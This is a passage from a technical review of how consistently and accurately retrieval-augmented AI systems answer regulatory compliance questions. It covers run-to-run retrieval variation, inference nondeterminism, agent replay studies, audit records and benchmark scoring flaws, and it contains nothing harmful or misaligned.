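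The evidence for this is good but not complete. Each answer quotes its sources, so different sources almost guarantee a different text. It is more informative that the same sources usually led to the same answer. But a service that sometimes returned a stored copy of an earlier answer would produce the same pattern, and an outside audit can't easily rule this out. In the small communities, a quarter of the pairs with identical sources still had noticeably different answers, so the writing step also causes some of the variation.

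The audit also measured whether the service retrieved the post that the researchers had used to write each question. It did so for only 35.7% of questions in the large communities and 42.6% in the small ones, but this outcome rarely changed between runs. Agreement between runs was 0.87 and 0.85 respectively, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. As in the Adobe system, many of the failures recurred across runs. A service can therefore be more consistent at finding or missing a particular document than the overlap between its full lists suggests.

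Services that search the open web vary more. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) sent 50 shopping and business questions to two commercial models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, 30 times within a day. The average Jaccard overlap between the websites retrieved was 0.40 to 0.47 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.63 to 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was higher at high effort for both models. The recommended brands overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 when the question stayed the same, but by only 0.29 when the researchers replaced a word with a synonym or rearranged the sentence. Jack and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for a company that advises brands on their visibility in AI answers. The finding still matters for compliance teams, because two colleagues will rarely phrase a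 question the same way.

Pykälä and Kaski (2026) report the most extreme result in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. They gave Google's deep research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. Each report cited a median of 79 web pages, but the median Jaccard overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or one or two shared pages. The test used a single question with no fixed answer, and it counted two addresses for the same document as different sources. It shows how much an agent's sources can vary on the open web, but it is weak evidence about searches of a single rulebook.

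### Rulebooks

None of these experiments used regulatory text. ReproRAG searched web passages, Muthyam used Wikipedia, Adobe's system covers product documentation, and the Reddit audit covers personal advice. In some ways, a rulebook should be easier to search with consistent results, because it is small enough for an exact index and changes on known dates. But its provisions often have nearly identical wording, so their scores are close, and small changes in a query or a number format are more likely to reorder them.

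Answering a compliance question also often requires several provisions, but the Adobe study counted a run as successful if it retrieved one page. Suppose a system retrieves Rule 7.5 in nine runs out of ten and Rule 1.4 in eight. It retrieves both in only seven or eight runs, and the others lack the exemption, the definition or both. A firm that tests its own system should count a run as successful only if the context contains every provision the answer needs.

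When a question succeeds in some runs and fails in others, the firm can find the cause by sending the queries from one run to the index ten more times. If the retrieved lists differ, the cause is the index, its replicas or a recent update. If they are identical, the model's planning caused the difference.

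## Repeatable answers and what an auditor needs

Two runs that retrieve the same passages in the same order can still produce different answers. Setting the temperature to zero makes this rarer but does not prevent it. *GYROval* (2026), a study of language models' cultural values, reports that Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature zero, and that hosted services currently do not guarantee identical outputs.

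### Why temperature zero is not enough

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, starting with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a vast number of additions for each token it writes.

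When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices together 1,000 times on one graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit, although many developers had assumed that these processors do the additions in an unpredictable order. The variation comes from the server, which groups requests into batches of varying size to save time and divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish, while in a small batch several cores may share a sum and then combine their partial totals, which rounds differently. The same question from a compliance officer can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

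The differences are tiny, and they change the output only when two possible next tokens are almost equally probable. For the outage question, the model might give "72" a probability of 0.4001 and "five" 0.3999. A shift of 0.0003 in either figure can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer depends on which token the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts on several processors and models. They were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

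Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. If two runs had a 0.1% chance of diverging at each token, they would match 90% of the time over 100 tokens but only 37% over 1,000.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and most of the 80 versions came from later differences. When the researchers replaced the server's programs with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

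The replacement slows processing. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later added the method to it, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining overhead at about 34%. The slowdown can be larger when only some requests need deterministic answers. In *LLM-42* (2026), one such request slowed a whole batch of 11 and cut the server's output by 56%.

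These costs hardly matter to a compliance team that asks a few hundred questions a week, though they do matter to a company with millions of users. The team's main obstacle is lack of control over the server. A firm that already runs its own model for confidentiality can switch on a deterministic mode, but a customer of a hosted service usually cannot.

Repeatable answers can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives "72 hours" a probability of 55% and "five business days" 45%, it will answer "72 hours" every time at temperature zero, and the officer won't see that the two probabilities were close. *GYROval* cites a related warning from the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature may only turn variation between runs of the same question into variation between questions, which more runs cannot average out.

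### IBM's output-drift experiment

Khatchadourian and Franco measured how often a model's output matches across repeated runs of the same financial task. They tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing short client messages with a fixed disclaimer, and translating requests into SQL database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, with fixed random seeds, for a total of 480 runs.

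Their main measure is the normalized edit distance between two outputs. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, and divides by the length of the longer text:

d(s₁, s₂) = edits(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Two outputs count as identical only if d, the normalized edit distance between them, is 0. This test is deliberately strict, and a larger d does not necessarily mean a more serious change. "Five business days (Rule 7.5)" and "5 business days (Rule 7.5)" mean the same thing but are four edits apart over 29 characters, or 0.14. "72 hours (Rule 7.2)" and "24 hours (Rule 7.2)" are only two edits apart over 19 characters, or 0.11, though one of them is wrong.

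Khatchadourian and Franco measure factual drift with a separate comparison of source tags and figures, which ignores differences of up to 5% between numbers. They chose 5% because accountants often treat smaller differences as immaterial. This tolerance suits profit figures but not compliance answers. If it is proportional, as they describe it, a 75-hour deadline would match a 72-hour one, and the year 2023 would match 2024.

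The table gives the share of identical outputs. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the range in which the true rate plausibly lies.

| Model and parameters | Service | Filing questions, temperature 0 | SQL, temperature 0 | Client messages, temperature 0 | Filing questions, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Ollama, local | 100% [80.6–100] | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
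| Granite 3, 8 billion | IBM watsonx.ai | 100% [80.6–100] | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | IBM watsonx.ai | 75.0% [50.9–91.3] | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Mistral Medium, "40B+" | IBM watsonx.ai | 56.3% [35.3–76.9] | 100% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | IBM watsonx.ai | 12.5% [3.5–36.0] | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models with seven or eight billion parameters are suitable for all regulated tasks and that the 120-billion-parameter model is "non-compliant". They also argue that inconsistency at that scale is an emergent property of the architecture.

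The results show that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make some systems' answers repeatable, and that answers to filing questions vary more than SQL, whose form leaves little freedom. They do not show that model size is the cause. By the paper's figures, Mistral Medium is smaller than Llama but less consistent. Each model ran on only one service, so a difference between two models may come from the server, its load or its software. Because no model ran on both local and cloud systems, the experiment also cannot support the claim that consistent behavior carries over between them.

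The clearest counterexample is the Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which is about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B and produced 1,000 identical texts once its server added numbers in a fixed order. Khatchadourian and Franco themselves cite that work as evidence that engineering can make output deterministic.

*Beyond Reproducibility* suggests another reason for differences between models. The models it tested had similar amounts of numerical variation, and it concludes that differences between them are more likely due to how they distribute probability among tokens or how long their answers are. GPT-OSS-120B writes out reasoning before it answers, so small differences have more text to affect. Khatchadourian and Franco do not publish output lengths.

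Sixteen runs is also a small sample, so a model that matched in all 16 could have a true match rate as low as 80.6%. The researchers used Fisher's exact test to compare the small models with GPT-OSS. For Llama's 12 matches in 16 runs against 16 in 16, the test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so chance could explain that gap, though it could not easily explain the results for Mistral or GPT-OSS.

The paper prints two sample prompts for each task but does not report results for each prompt. One filing question, on JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023, has a short numerical answer. Another is about Citigroup's primary risk factors, which a model can list in many acceptable ways, so a low consistency rate on that question would be weak evidence of unreliability. The published factual-drift figures cover only Qwen at temperature 0.2, so the 12.5% for GPT-OSS may reflect changed facts, changed wording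 or both.

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that their study did not test whether any answer was right. A small model that reported the wrong year's credit losses all 16 times would score 100% for consistency. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they recommend.

### Replaying an agent's work

A system that calls tools can give the same answer twice but take different steps to reach it. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented cases. In one task, an agent reviewed a transaction alert and chose whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the other, it handled an error in financial data and chose whether to repair, escalate or quarantine the record.

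The measure is unanimity, the share of cases on which every run agrees:

U = (cases on which all k runs agree) / (all cases)

Like the every-run rate, unanimity falls as the number of runs rises. If independent runs of a case give one decision with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, the chance that all k agree is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 0.9, the probability that all runs agree is 73% for three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) and about 43% for eight. The table shows the results on data errors.

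| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

GPT-OSS gave the same decision in all eight runs for 84% of cases, and Sonnet matched that figure over only three runs. If every case were equally variable, Sonnet's figure would fall to about 63% over eight runs. It would fall less if most cases were stable and a few changed often.

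Sonnet repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its sequence of tool calls on only 26%. In one case, all three runs on a trade with a negative price ended in quarantine, but only the first also called the tool that escalates the case to a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference.

GPT-OSS also changed its decision on three transaction alerts where its sequence of tools stayed the same. Across all the alerts, it repeated the sequence on 92% of cases and the decision on 86%. Checking only the sequence or only the decision can therefore miss changes in the other.

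Some of the agreement may come from the software around the model. When the program could not find a valid decision in the output, it filled in the last option on the list, which was "quarantine" for data errors. The logs do not show which decisions were defaults. The logs for the Claude models also recorded a temperature of zero when the requests did not set one.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study by the same researcher, avoided several of these weaknesses. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases and recorded the inputs and results of every tool call. It measured the share of runs that matched the most common outcome. With three runs, this share cannot fall below 33%.

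| Compared across runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in one run it searched the repair history with a slightly different term and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. An agent answering a compliance question may similarly cite Rule 7.2 in every run but look for exemptions in only some.

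*DFAH-Bench* also gives direct evidence that the more repeatable of two systems can be the less accurate one. Khatchadourian tested two automatic gates that decided whether a banking agent had enough evidence to act. The test states followed explicit rules, so the correct verdict for each was known. Each gate judged every state three times.

| Measure | Gate that writes a decision | Gate that picks a category |
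|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between runs | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| States judged wrongly all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |

The gate that picked a category gave the same answer on repeated runs more often than the other gate, but it was wrong far more often. A firm that chose between them on consistency would pick the less accurate one.

Khatchadourian also warns that the older runs cannot be used to rank architectures, because the models differed in provider, settings and number of runs. The same objection applies to the size tiers in the 2025 paper.

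### Whether compliance requires identical outputs

The case for small models rests on a chain of premises, which Khatchadourian and Franco do not set out separately:

1. Regulators require firms to be able to reproduce an AI system's decisions months or years later.
2. Reproducing a decision means producing the identical output again.
3. Large models cannot do this, even at temperature zero.
4. Firms should therefore use small models for regulated work.

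Large models can give repeatable answers, as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model did. In practice, customers of many hosted services cannot get repeatable answers because they do not control the server.

According to Khatchadourian and Franco, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, requires "consistent and traceable decision-making". That wording does not require a system to repeat its answers exactly. Two answers are consistent if both give a firm with 30 staff five business days and cite Rules 7.5 and 1.4, and a log can make each one traceable.

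They also quote the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, as asking firms to "document all AI outcomes", but that phrase is not in the letter they cite. In the letter, CFTC staff (2024) remind firms that existing duties, including those on record-keeping, disclosure and risk management, still apply when they use AI. For example, a fund operator that updates a disclosure document with generative AI remains responsible for meeting the disclosure rules. Exchanges and clearing houses must also give notice of material planned changes that may affect the reliability of their automated systems, which could include a change of model. The staff state that the letter creates no new binding rules.

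For banks, Khatchadourian and Franco relied on SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to determine suitable controls through their own risk management. It is not enforceable, but the agencies can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

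Under the guidance, banks should check whether the models it covers perform as expected. They should compare outputs with real outcomes, monitor performance as conditions change, and keep adequate documentation. The sections on these subjects do not call for identical outputs. Comparing outputs with real outcomes is closer to a test of correctness, which the IBM experiment did not include.

Supervisors have begun to fill the gap for generative AI. In the fall of 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. It covers testing, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability, among other components. Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure,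 however technically sophisticated the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

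None of these documents supports the idea that an auditor will reject an answer because a second run produces different wording. The FCA's rule on orderly records and the logging practices that FINRA describes also concern the records a firm keeps rather than whether a system can reproduce an answer.

Defining reproduction as identical output also has a practical flaw, because a rerun matches the original only if the firm has preserved everything that produced it. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a new processor or software version may change the result even when repeated runs on one machine agree. The firm would also need the old index, since a current index should give a different answer once a rule has changed. If Rule 7.2 moved from 24 to 72 hours in January, an auditor examining a December answer would need the December text. A firm that can rerun the question faithfully therefore already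 has most of the records it would need to explain the original answer without a rerun.

### Keeping the run that was used

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a model's runs vary and controlling what happens to the results. They write about software development, where a model may produce different programs that all pass the same tests. Before a run, the firm fixes the properties that matter and the conditions a result must meet. The model may then work in any way, but its result remains a draft until it passes the check. The firm records the starting state, the path the run took, the outcome of the check and the accepted result. The paper reports no experiment, so it leaves the proposal's benefits untested.

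For the outage question, the relevant properties would be the deadline, the provisions cited and their versions. A check could confirm that the cited rules exist, were in force on the date of the outage and contain the quoted words. An officer could then approve the answer. "Five business days" and "5 business days" would count as the same deadline, but "72 hours" would count as a different one.

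Such a check would still pass "72 hours (Rule 7.2)", so the officer or a further check must ask whether an exemption applies.

The two studies of agents suggest what the record should contain.

| Item | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question and the date of the event | Whether the user mentioned the 30 staff and when the outage occurred |
| Every retrieved passage, in order, with its version | Whether the model received Rules 7.5 and 1.4 |
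| The model version and the settings actually sent | Whether the temperature in the log matches the request |
| The raw output and the program's reading of it | Whether the model made a choice or the software filled in a default |
| Every attempt, including discarded ones | Whether someone repeated the question until the answer was convenient |
| The checks and the person who approved the answer | Who accepted "72 hours", and on what basis |

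Storage is a minor expense. The Ontario system retrieves 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text per question, or roughly 100 kilobytes, so logging 500 questions a week would take less than three gigabytes a year. Confidential questions need the same protection in the log as elsewhere.

A firm must keep the text of each passage even if it also stores a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Storing only hashes would save space, but a hash can show only that a passage has changed, not what it contained.

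Records that agree with each other can still be incomplete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all the calls from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged records, since the other half came from cases in which the tools were optional. Comparing each record with a separate log, written when each tool finished, caught every deletion. A compliance system can do the same by having the search program log the passages it returns and comparing that log with the prompt the model received.

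The record of a single run cannot show how consistently the system gives that answer. If the system gives a firm with 30 staff the right deadline in six runs out of ten, the record of a correct run looks the same as one from a system that is always right. Repeated tests are therefore still useful as a measurement before the system goes into service and after each change. The firm can ask a fixed set of questions ten times each, compare the deadlines and provisions in the answers, and send any question whose answers vary to a person. It should also check the stable answers against the rulebook.

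Repeatability matters more when the output takes effect without review. Khatchadourian and Franco give the example of a bank that must show that identical customers receive identical credit decisions. If two such customers received opposite decisions, a good record would document the unequal treatment but not excuse it. The bank therefore has reason to use deterministic serving, or to have the model only extract facts and an ordinary program apply the rule. The wording of the explanation can still differ between the customers, as long as the decision is the same.

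## How often regulatory answers are right

A full record of a run shows the system's answer and the passages it had, but someone still has to judge whether the answer was right. Researchers judge correctness in several ways, and the same answer can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the search returns only Rule 7.2 of the invented rulebook, and the system tells the payment firm with 30 staff, "A firm must report a material outage within 72 hours."

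| Kind of test | What the tester compares | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The chosen option with the correct one | Wrong |
| Clause match | The provision named with the one an expert chose | Wrong |
| Reference claims | Each claim with a reference answer | Wrong |
| Supported claims | Each claim with the retrieved passages | Right |
| Obligations covered | The duties in the retrieved passages with those in the answer | Right |
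| Expert judgment | The whole answer with the law | Wrong |

This answer passes checks of support and coverage because they compare it with the retrieved passages, and the search missed Rule 7.5. A published accuracy figure is therefore of little use without knowing what the answers were compared with.

### The closed-book control on ObliQA

Gokhan and colleagues, who built the ObliQA questions on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks, also introduced a score for the answers. RePASs, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score, combines support and coverage in one number. It relies on small models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and it has three terms:

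- **Entailment (E).** For each sentence of the answer, the program finds the passage sentence most likely to entail it. E is the average of these probabilities.
- **Contradiction (C).** The program does the same with the passage sentence most likely to contradict each answer sentence.
- **Obligation coverage (OC).** A classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. OC is the share of them that some answer sentence entails with a probability above 0.7.

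RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) / 3

The 1 and the 3 keep the result between 0 and 1.

Deußer and colleagues tested whether this score depends on retrieval at all. They asked two seven-billion-parameter models the ObliQA questions without any passages, then scored the answers against the withheld passages.

| Model | Setting | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
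| Qwen2.5-7B | With retrieval | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | No passages | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | With retrieval | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

For Qwen, the formula gives (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) / 3 = 0.657 without passages and (0.894 − 0.189 + 0.301 + 1) / 3 = 0.669 with retrieval. The published figure for retrieval is 0.668, and the difference is due to rounding. Despite the similar scores, when Deußer and colleagues read the closed-book answers, they found that the prose was plausible but misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing.

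The scores are close because a rise in contradiction nearly offset the gain in coverage. Retrieval raised Qwen's coverage by 0.132 and its entailment by 0.011, but raised contradiction by 0.108. The net gain of 0.035, divided by three, is about 0.012. Contradiction rose because an answer that states a specific duty can conflict with some passage, while vague advice such as "notify the regulator promptly" conflicts with almost nothing. Vague sentences also do well on entailment, which needs only one supporting sentence anywhere in the passages.

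An answer can also score well without covering any obligation. If it copies one sentence from the passages and contradicts nothing, E is 1 and the other two terms are 0. Its score is then 2/3, or 0.667, about the same as the full pipeline's.

Exceptions make matters worse because they can lower the score of a correct answer. If the context holds only Rule 7.2, the 72-hour answer has full entailment, no contradiction and full coverage, so it scores a perfect 1. If the context holds Rules 7.2 and 7.5, and the system correctly answers that a small firm must report within five business days, the answer follows from Rule 7.5 but appears to contradict Rule 7.2. With an invented contradiction probability of 0.9, and one of the two obligations covered, this correct answer scores (1 − 0.9 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.53. Deußer and colleagues found a similar problem with questions about Australian court decisions.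 Judgments often set out arguments that the court then rejects, so a correct summary contradicts part of its source.

Answers also score higher when they list everything. The highest result on ObliQA, 0.735, came from a distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. It covered 88% of the obligations in the passages but had the lowest entailment and highest contradiction of the five models tested. A compliance officer would have to pick the relevant duty out of a long list that includes unsupported statements.

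Deußer and colleagues trained three small models on 150 to 200 questions each, with answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote. They left the right passage out of 30% of the training examples so that the models would learn to say when the text does not settle the question. RePASs rose by 0.040 to 0.072. They call this a gain in the score and rightly do not claim that the answers rely more on the passages. Qwen's coverage, the one term that clearly separated answers with and without retrieval, did rise from 0.301 to 0.409. But three worked examples in the prompt brought Qwen to the same RePASs of 0.725 without training, and two of the three trained models did worse than before on the Australian questions.

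The control covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, both small models compressed to run on cheap hardware. But the weakness is in the formula, so a stronger model would not remove it. Any firm that scores its own system automatically can run the same control by repeating its test questions with retrieval switched off. If the score hardly changes, it does not measure what the documents contribute.

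### Multiple choice on radio regulations

El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, built a multiple-choice test from the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, the binding international rules on the use of radio frequencies. Each answer is marked right or wrong, so vague answers get no credit. One language model wrote four-option questions from passages sampled across the documents, and a second model, trained on telecommunications text, discarded the poor ones. People then removed questions that were obviously illogical.

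GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly from memory. When the researchers gave it the full documents without a search step, it answered 59.6%. With retrieved passages it reached 70.9%. These figures include lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 59.0% corresponds to knowing about 45% of the answers, and 70.9% to knowing about 61%. Retrieval helped a 14-billion-parameter model even more, by 23 points, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 3.

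El Kassimi and colleagues report that their search found the right passage up to 97% of the time. If that figure is right, GPT-4o had the right text and still answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly. Part of this gap may come from the retrieval measure, which counts a search as successful if 70% of the right passage's words appear, in order, in the retrieved text. The best setting retrieved seven chunks of 700 words, and in nearly 5,000 words of similar regulatory prose, many of those words will appear by coincidence. Some answer keys may also be wrong, since no expert checked them systematically. Wrong keys would lower the highest achievable score by an unknown amount.

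### Claims about the GDPR and the civil code

Compliance staff do not choose from four answers, so other researchers grade free-text answers by breaking them into claims, each a single factual statement. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used 149 English questions on the GDPR and 168 French questions on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert reviewed them all. The study paired each of two search methods, BM25 and a dense retriever called E5, with each of four language models. The table shows three of the eight combinations, with percentages averaged over the questions.

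| System | Law | Answer's claims found in the reference | Reference claims found in the answer | Answer's claims supported by retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and GPT-5 | GDPR | 49.6 | 78.2 | 90.9 |
| E5 and GPT-4o | GDPR | 59.8 | 63.2 | 89.1 |
| BM25 and Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GDPR | 45.0 | 62.1 | 93.3 |
| BM25 and GPT-5 | Civil code | 66.4 | 84.2 | 98.1 |
| E5 and GPT-4o | Civil code | 69.7 | 66.6 | 94.0 |
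| BM25 and Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Civil code | 43.6 | 45.5 | 76.1 |

On the GDPR, the retrieved text supported about nine in ten of GPT-5's claims, but only half matched the reference answer. The other half could still be correct. Of all its claims, 47.5% were missing from the reference but followed from a relevant passage, 1.4% followed from an irrelevant one, and 1.5% had no support anywhere.

Das and colleagues suggest that the models misread or overgeneralized the relevant passages, but many of these claims may be true statements that the reference leaves out. If the reference answer to the outage question is "five business days", an answer that correctly adds "larger firms have 72 hours" loses marks in the same category as one that wrongly gives the small firm 72 hours, because the figure comes from a relevant passage in both cases. The measure therefore puts GPT-5's error rate on the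 GDPR somewhere between a few percent of claims and half of them, too wide a range to act on.

Das and colleagues compared the claim-checking program's verdicts with the expert's on 838 claims. The program recognized most of the supported claims, but it found only 9 of the 31 that contradicted the law, and about 60 of the roughly 70 claims it flagged as contradictions were false alarms. It ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model might do better. Contradictions are the errors that matter most in compliance work, so a firm that buys an automatic checker should test it on answers with deliberately altered deadlines.

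The French civil code results also look unreliable. The search runs before the language model writes anything, so the choice of model should not affect what the search finds. But BM25 retrieved 65.1% of the reference claims when Llama wrote the answers and 90.8% when GPT-5 did. Something besides the language model must have changed between those runs, so the French results cannot show how much of GPT-5's lead over Llama comes from the model. The question set also has only three questions that depend on a date or a jurisdiction.

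### Matching risks to security standards

Auditors often need a clause number more than an explanation. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, used 93 descriptions of security risks from Stratsys, a Swedish compliance software company. A security expert had matched each risk to ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used international catalogue of security controls, and to guidance on the NIS2 directive that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published in June 2025.

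GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each identified the clauses twice, once without retrieval and once by choosing from five clauses that a hybrid search returned. They later assessed how fully the firm's existing controls covered the clause.

| Measure | GPT-5.1, memory | GPT-5.1, retrieval | Opus 4.6, memory | Opus 4.6, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO clause exactly right | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
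| ENISA clause exactly right | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |
| Level of coverage exactly right | 59.1% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Retrieval reduced the gap between the two models on the ISO clauses from 43 points to 5.3. The remaining gap amounts to five risks and could be due to chance. Retrieval did not significantly change Opus 4.6's result on a standard that the model already knew. Neither model could name any ENISA clause from memory, probably because the guidance was too new for their training data. The best models may not need retrieval for familiar standards until those standards are revised. The German tenancy rule that changed in 2025 shows how a model that answers from memory fails after an amendment.

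In the ENISA figures, the search included the right clause among the five it retrieved for 59 of the 93 risks and missed it for the other 34. For the 59 risks where the right clause was retrieved, GPT-5.1 chose it for 31 and Opus 4.6 for 33, so they missed it for 28 and 26 respectively. Using a stronger model made almost no difference here.

The thesis's summary reports a coverage score of 98.9% for GPT-5.1 with retrieval, but this relaxed score accepts "partially covered" where the expert's answer was "covered". The system never used the label "covered". It gave the right label to 61 of the 62 risks with missing or partial controls, and marked all 31 fully covered risks as "partially covered". Mariyanayagam regards this as the safer kind of error, which is true of any single case. But a compliance team would have to investigate 31 gaps that do not exist, and people who receive many false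 alarms tend to stop reading them.

The thesis also compares ways of grading the system's recommendations for closing each gap. On ISO clauses, GPT-5.1's answers from memory scored slightly higher than its answers with retrieval on a measure of shared wording. Opus 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the answers with retrieval in 80.7% of pairs. A human security expert rated samples of both at about 4.5 out of 5, with no significant difference. The answers with retrieval were longer (395 words against 342), and the judge model may have rewarded detail that the expert did not need. In seven of 11 written comments, the expert said the generated risk descriptions were too wordy.

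The reported effect of retrieval is much larger in a test on medical devices. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, had experts label which Chinese and American standards apply to 105 devices. A system with retrieval assigned the right label 71% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-3.5 without documents. The 14% is low partly because GPT-3.5 had to recall standards by number. The 71% is hard to trust because the paper describes a fallback routine that takes labels from the answer key during evaluation "for consistency tests". If that routine supplied any of the scored labels, the 71% is too high.

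### Facts spread across bank documents

Answering the outage question takes two provisions, and answering a bank's questions often takes several documents. In *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues built FinDoc-RAG, a set of more than 600 questions, from 46 documents of the Swiss bank UBS, including legal policies, product descriptions and investment guides. They graded each question by how many facts and documents it takes to answer. Four systems answered the questions with default settings, and a language model judged whether each answer kept the meaning of the reference answer.

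| Type of question | Lowest of the four systems | Highest of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from a long report | 0.742 | 0.844 |
| One fact, in the words of a customer without expertise | 0.211 | 0.796 |
| Two or three facts combined | 0.203 | 0.746 |
| Facts from at least three documents | 0.139 | 0.486 |
| Facts from every document in a related group | 0.159 | 0.476 |

The highest accuracy of any system falls from 0.84 on single-fact questions to about 0.48 on the hardest questions, which is a large drop. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.91 on single facts to 0.44 across documents, but the highest single-fact score in its results table is 0.844. The conclusion gives 0.84 and 0.31. The 0.31 is close to the average of all four systems on the hardest questions, so the conclusion seems to compare the best system on easy questions with a typical system on hard ones.

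Another type of cross-document question is an exception to this pattern, with scores from 0.75 to 1.00. All four scores are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that this level has very few questions, and human reviewers found half of the sampled questions ambiguous. So these scores do not offset the poor results on the harder levels.

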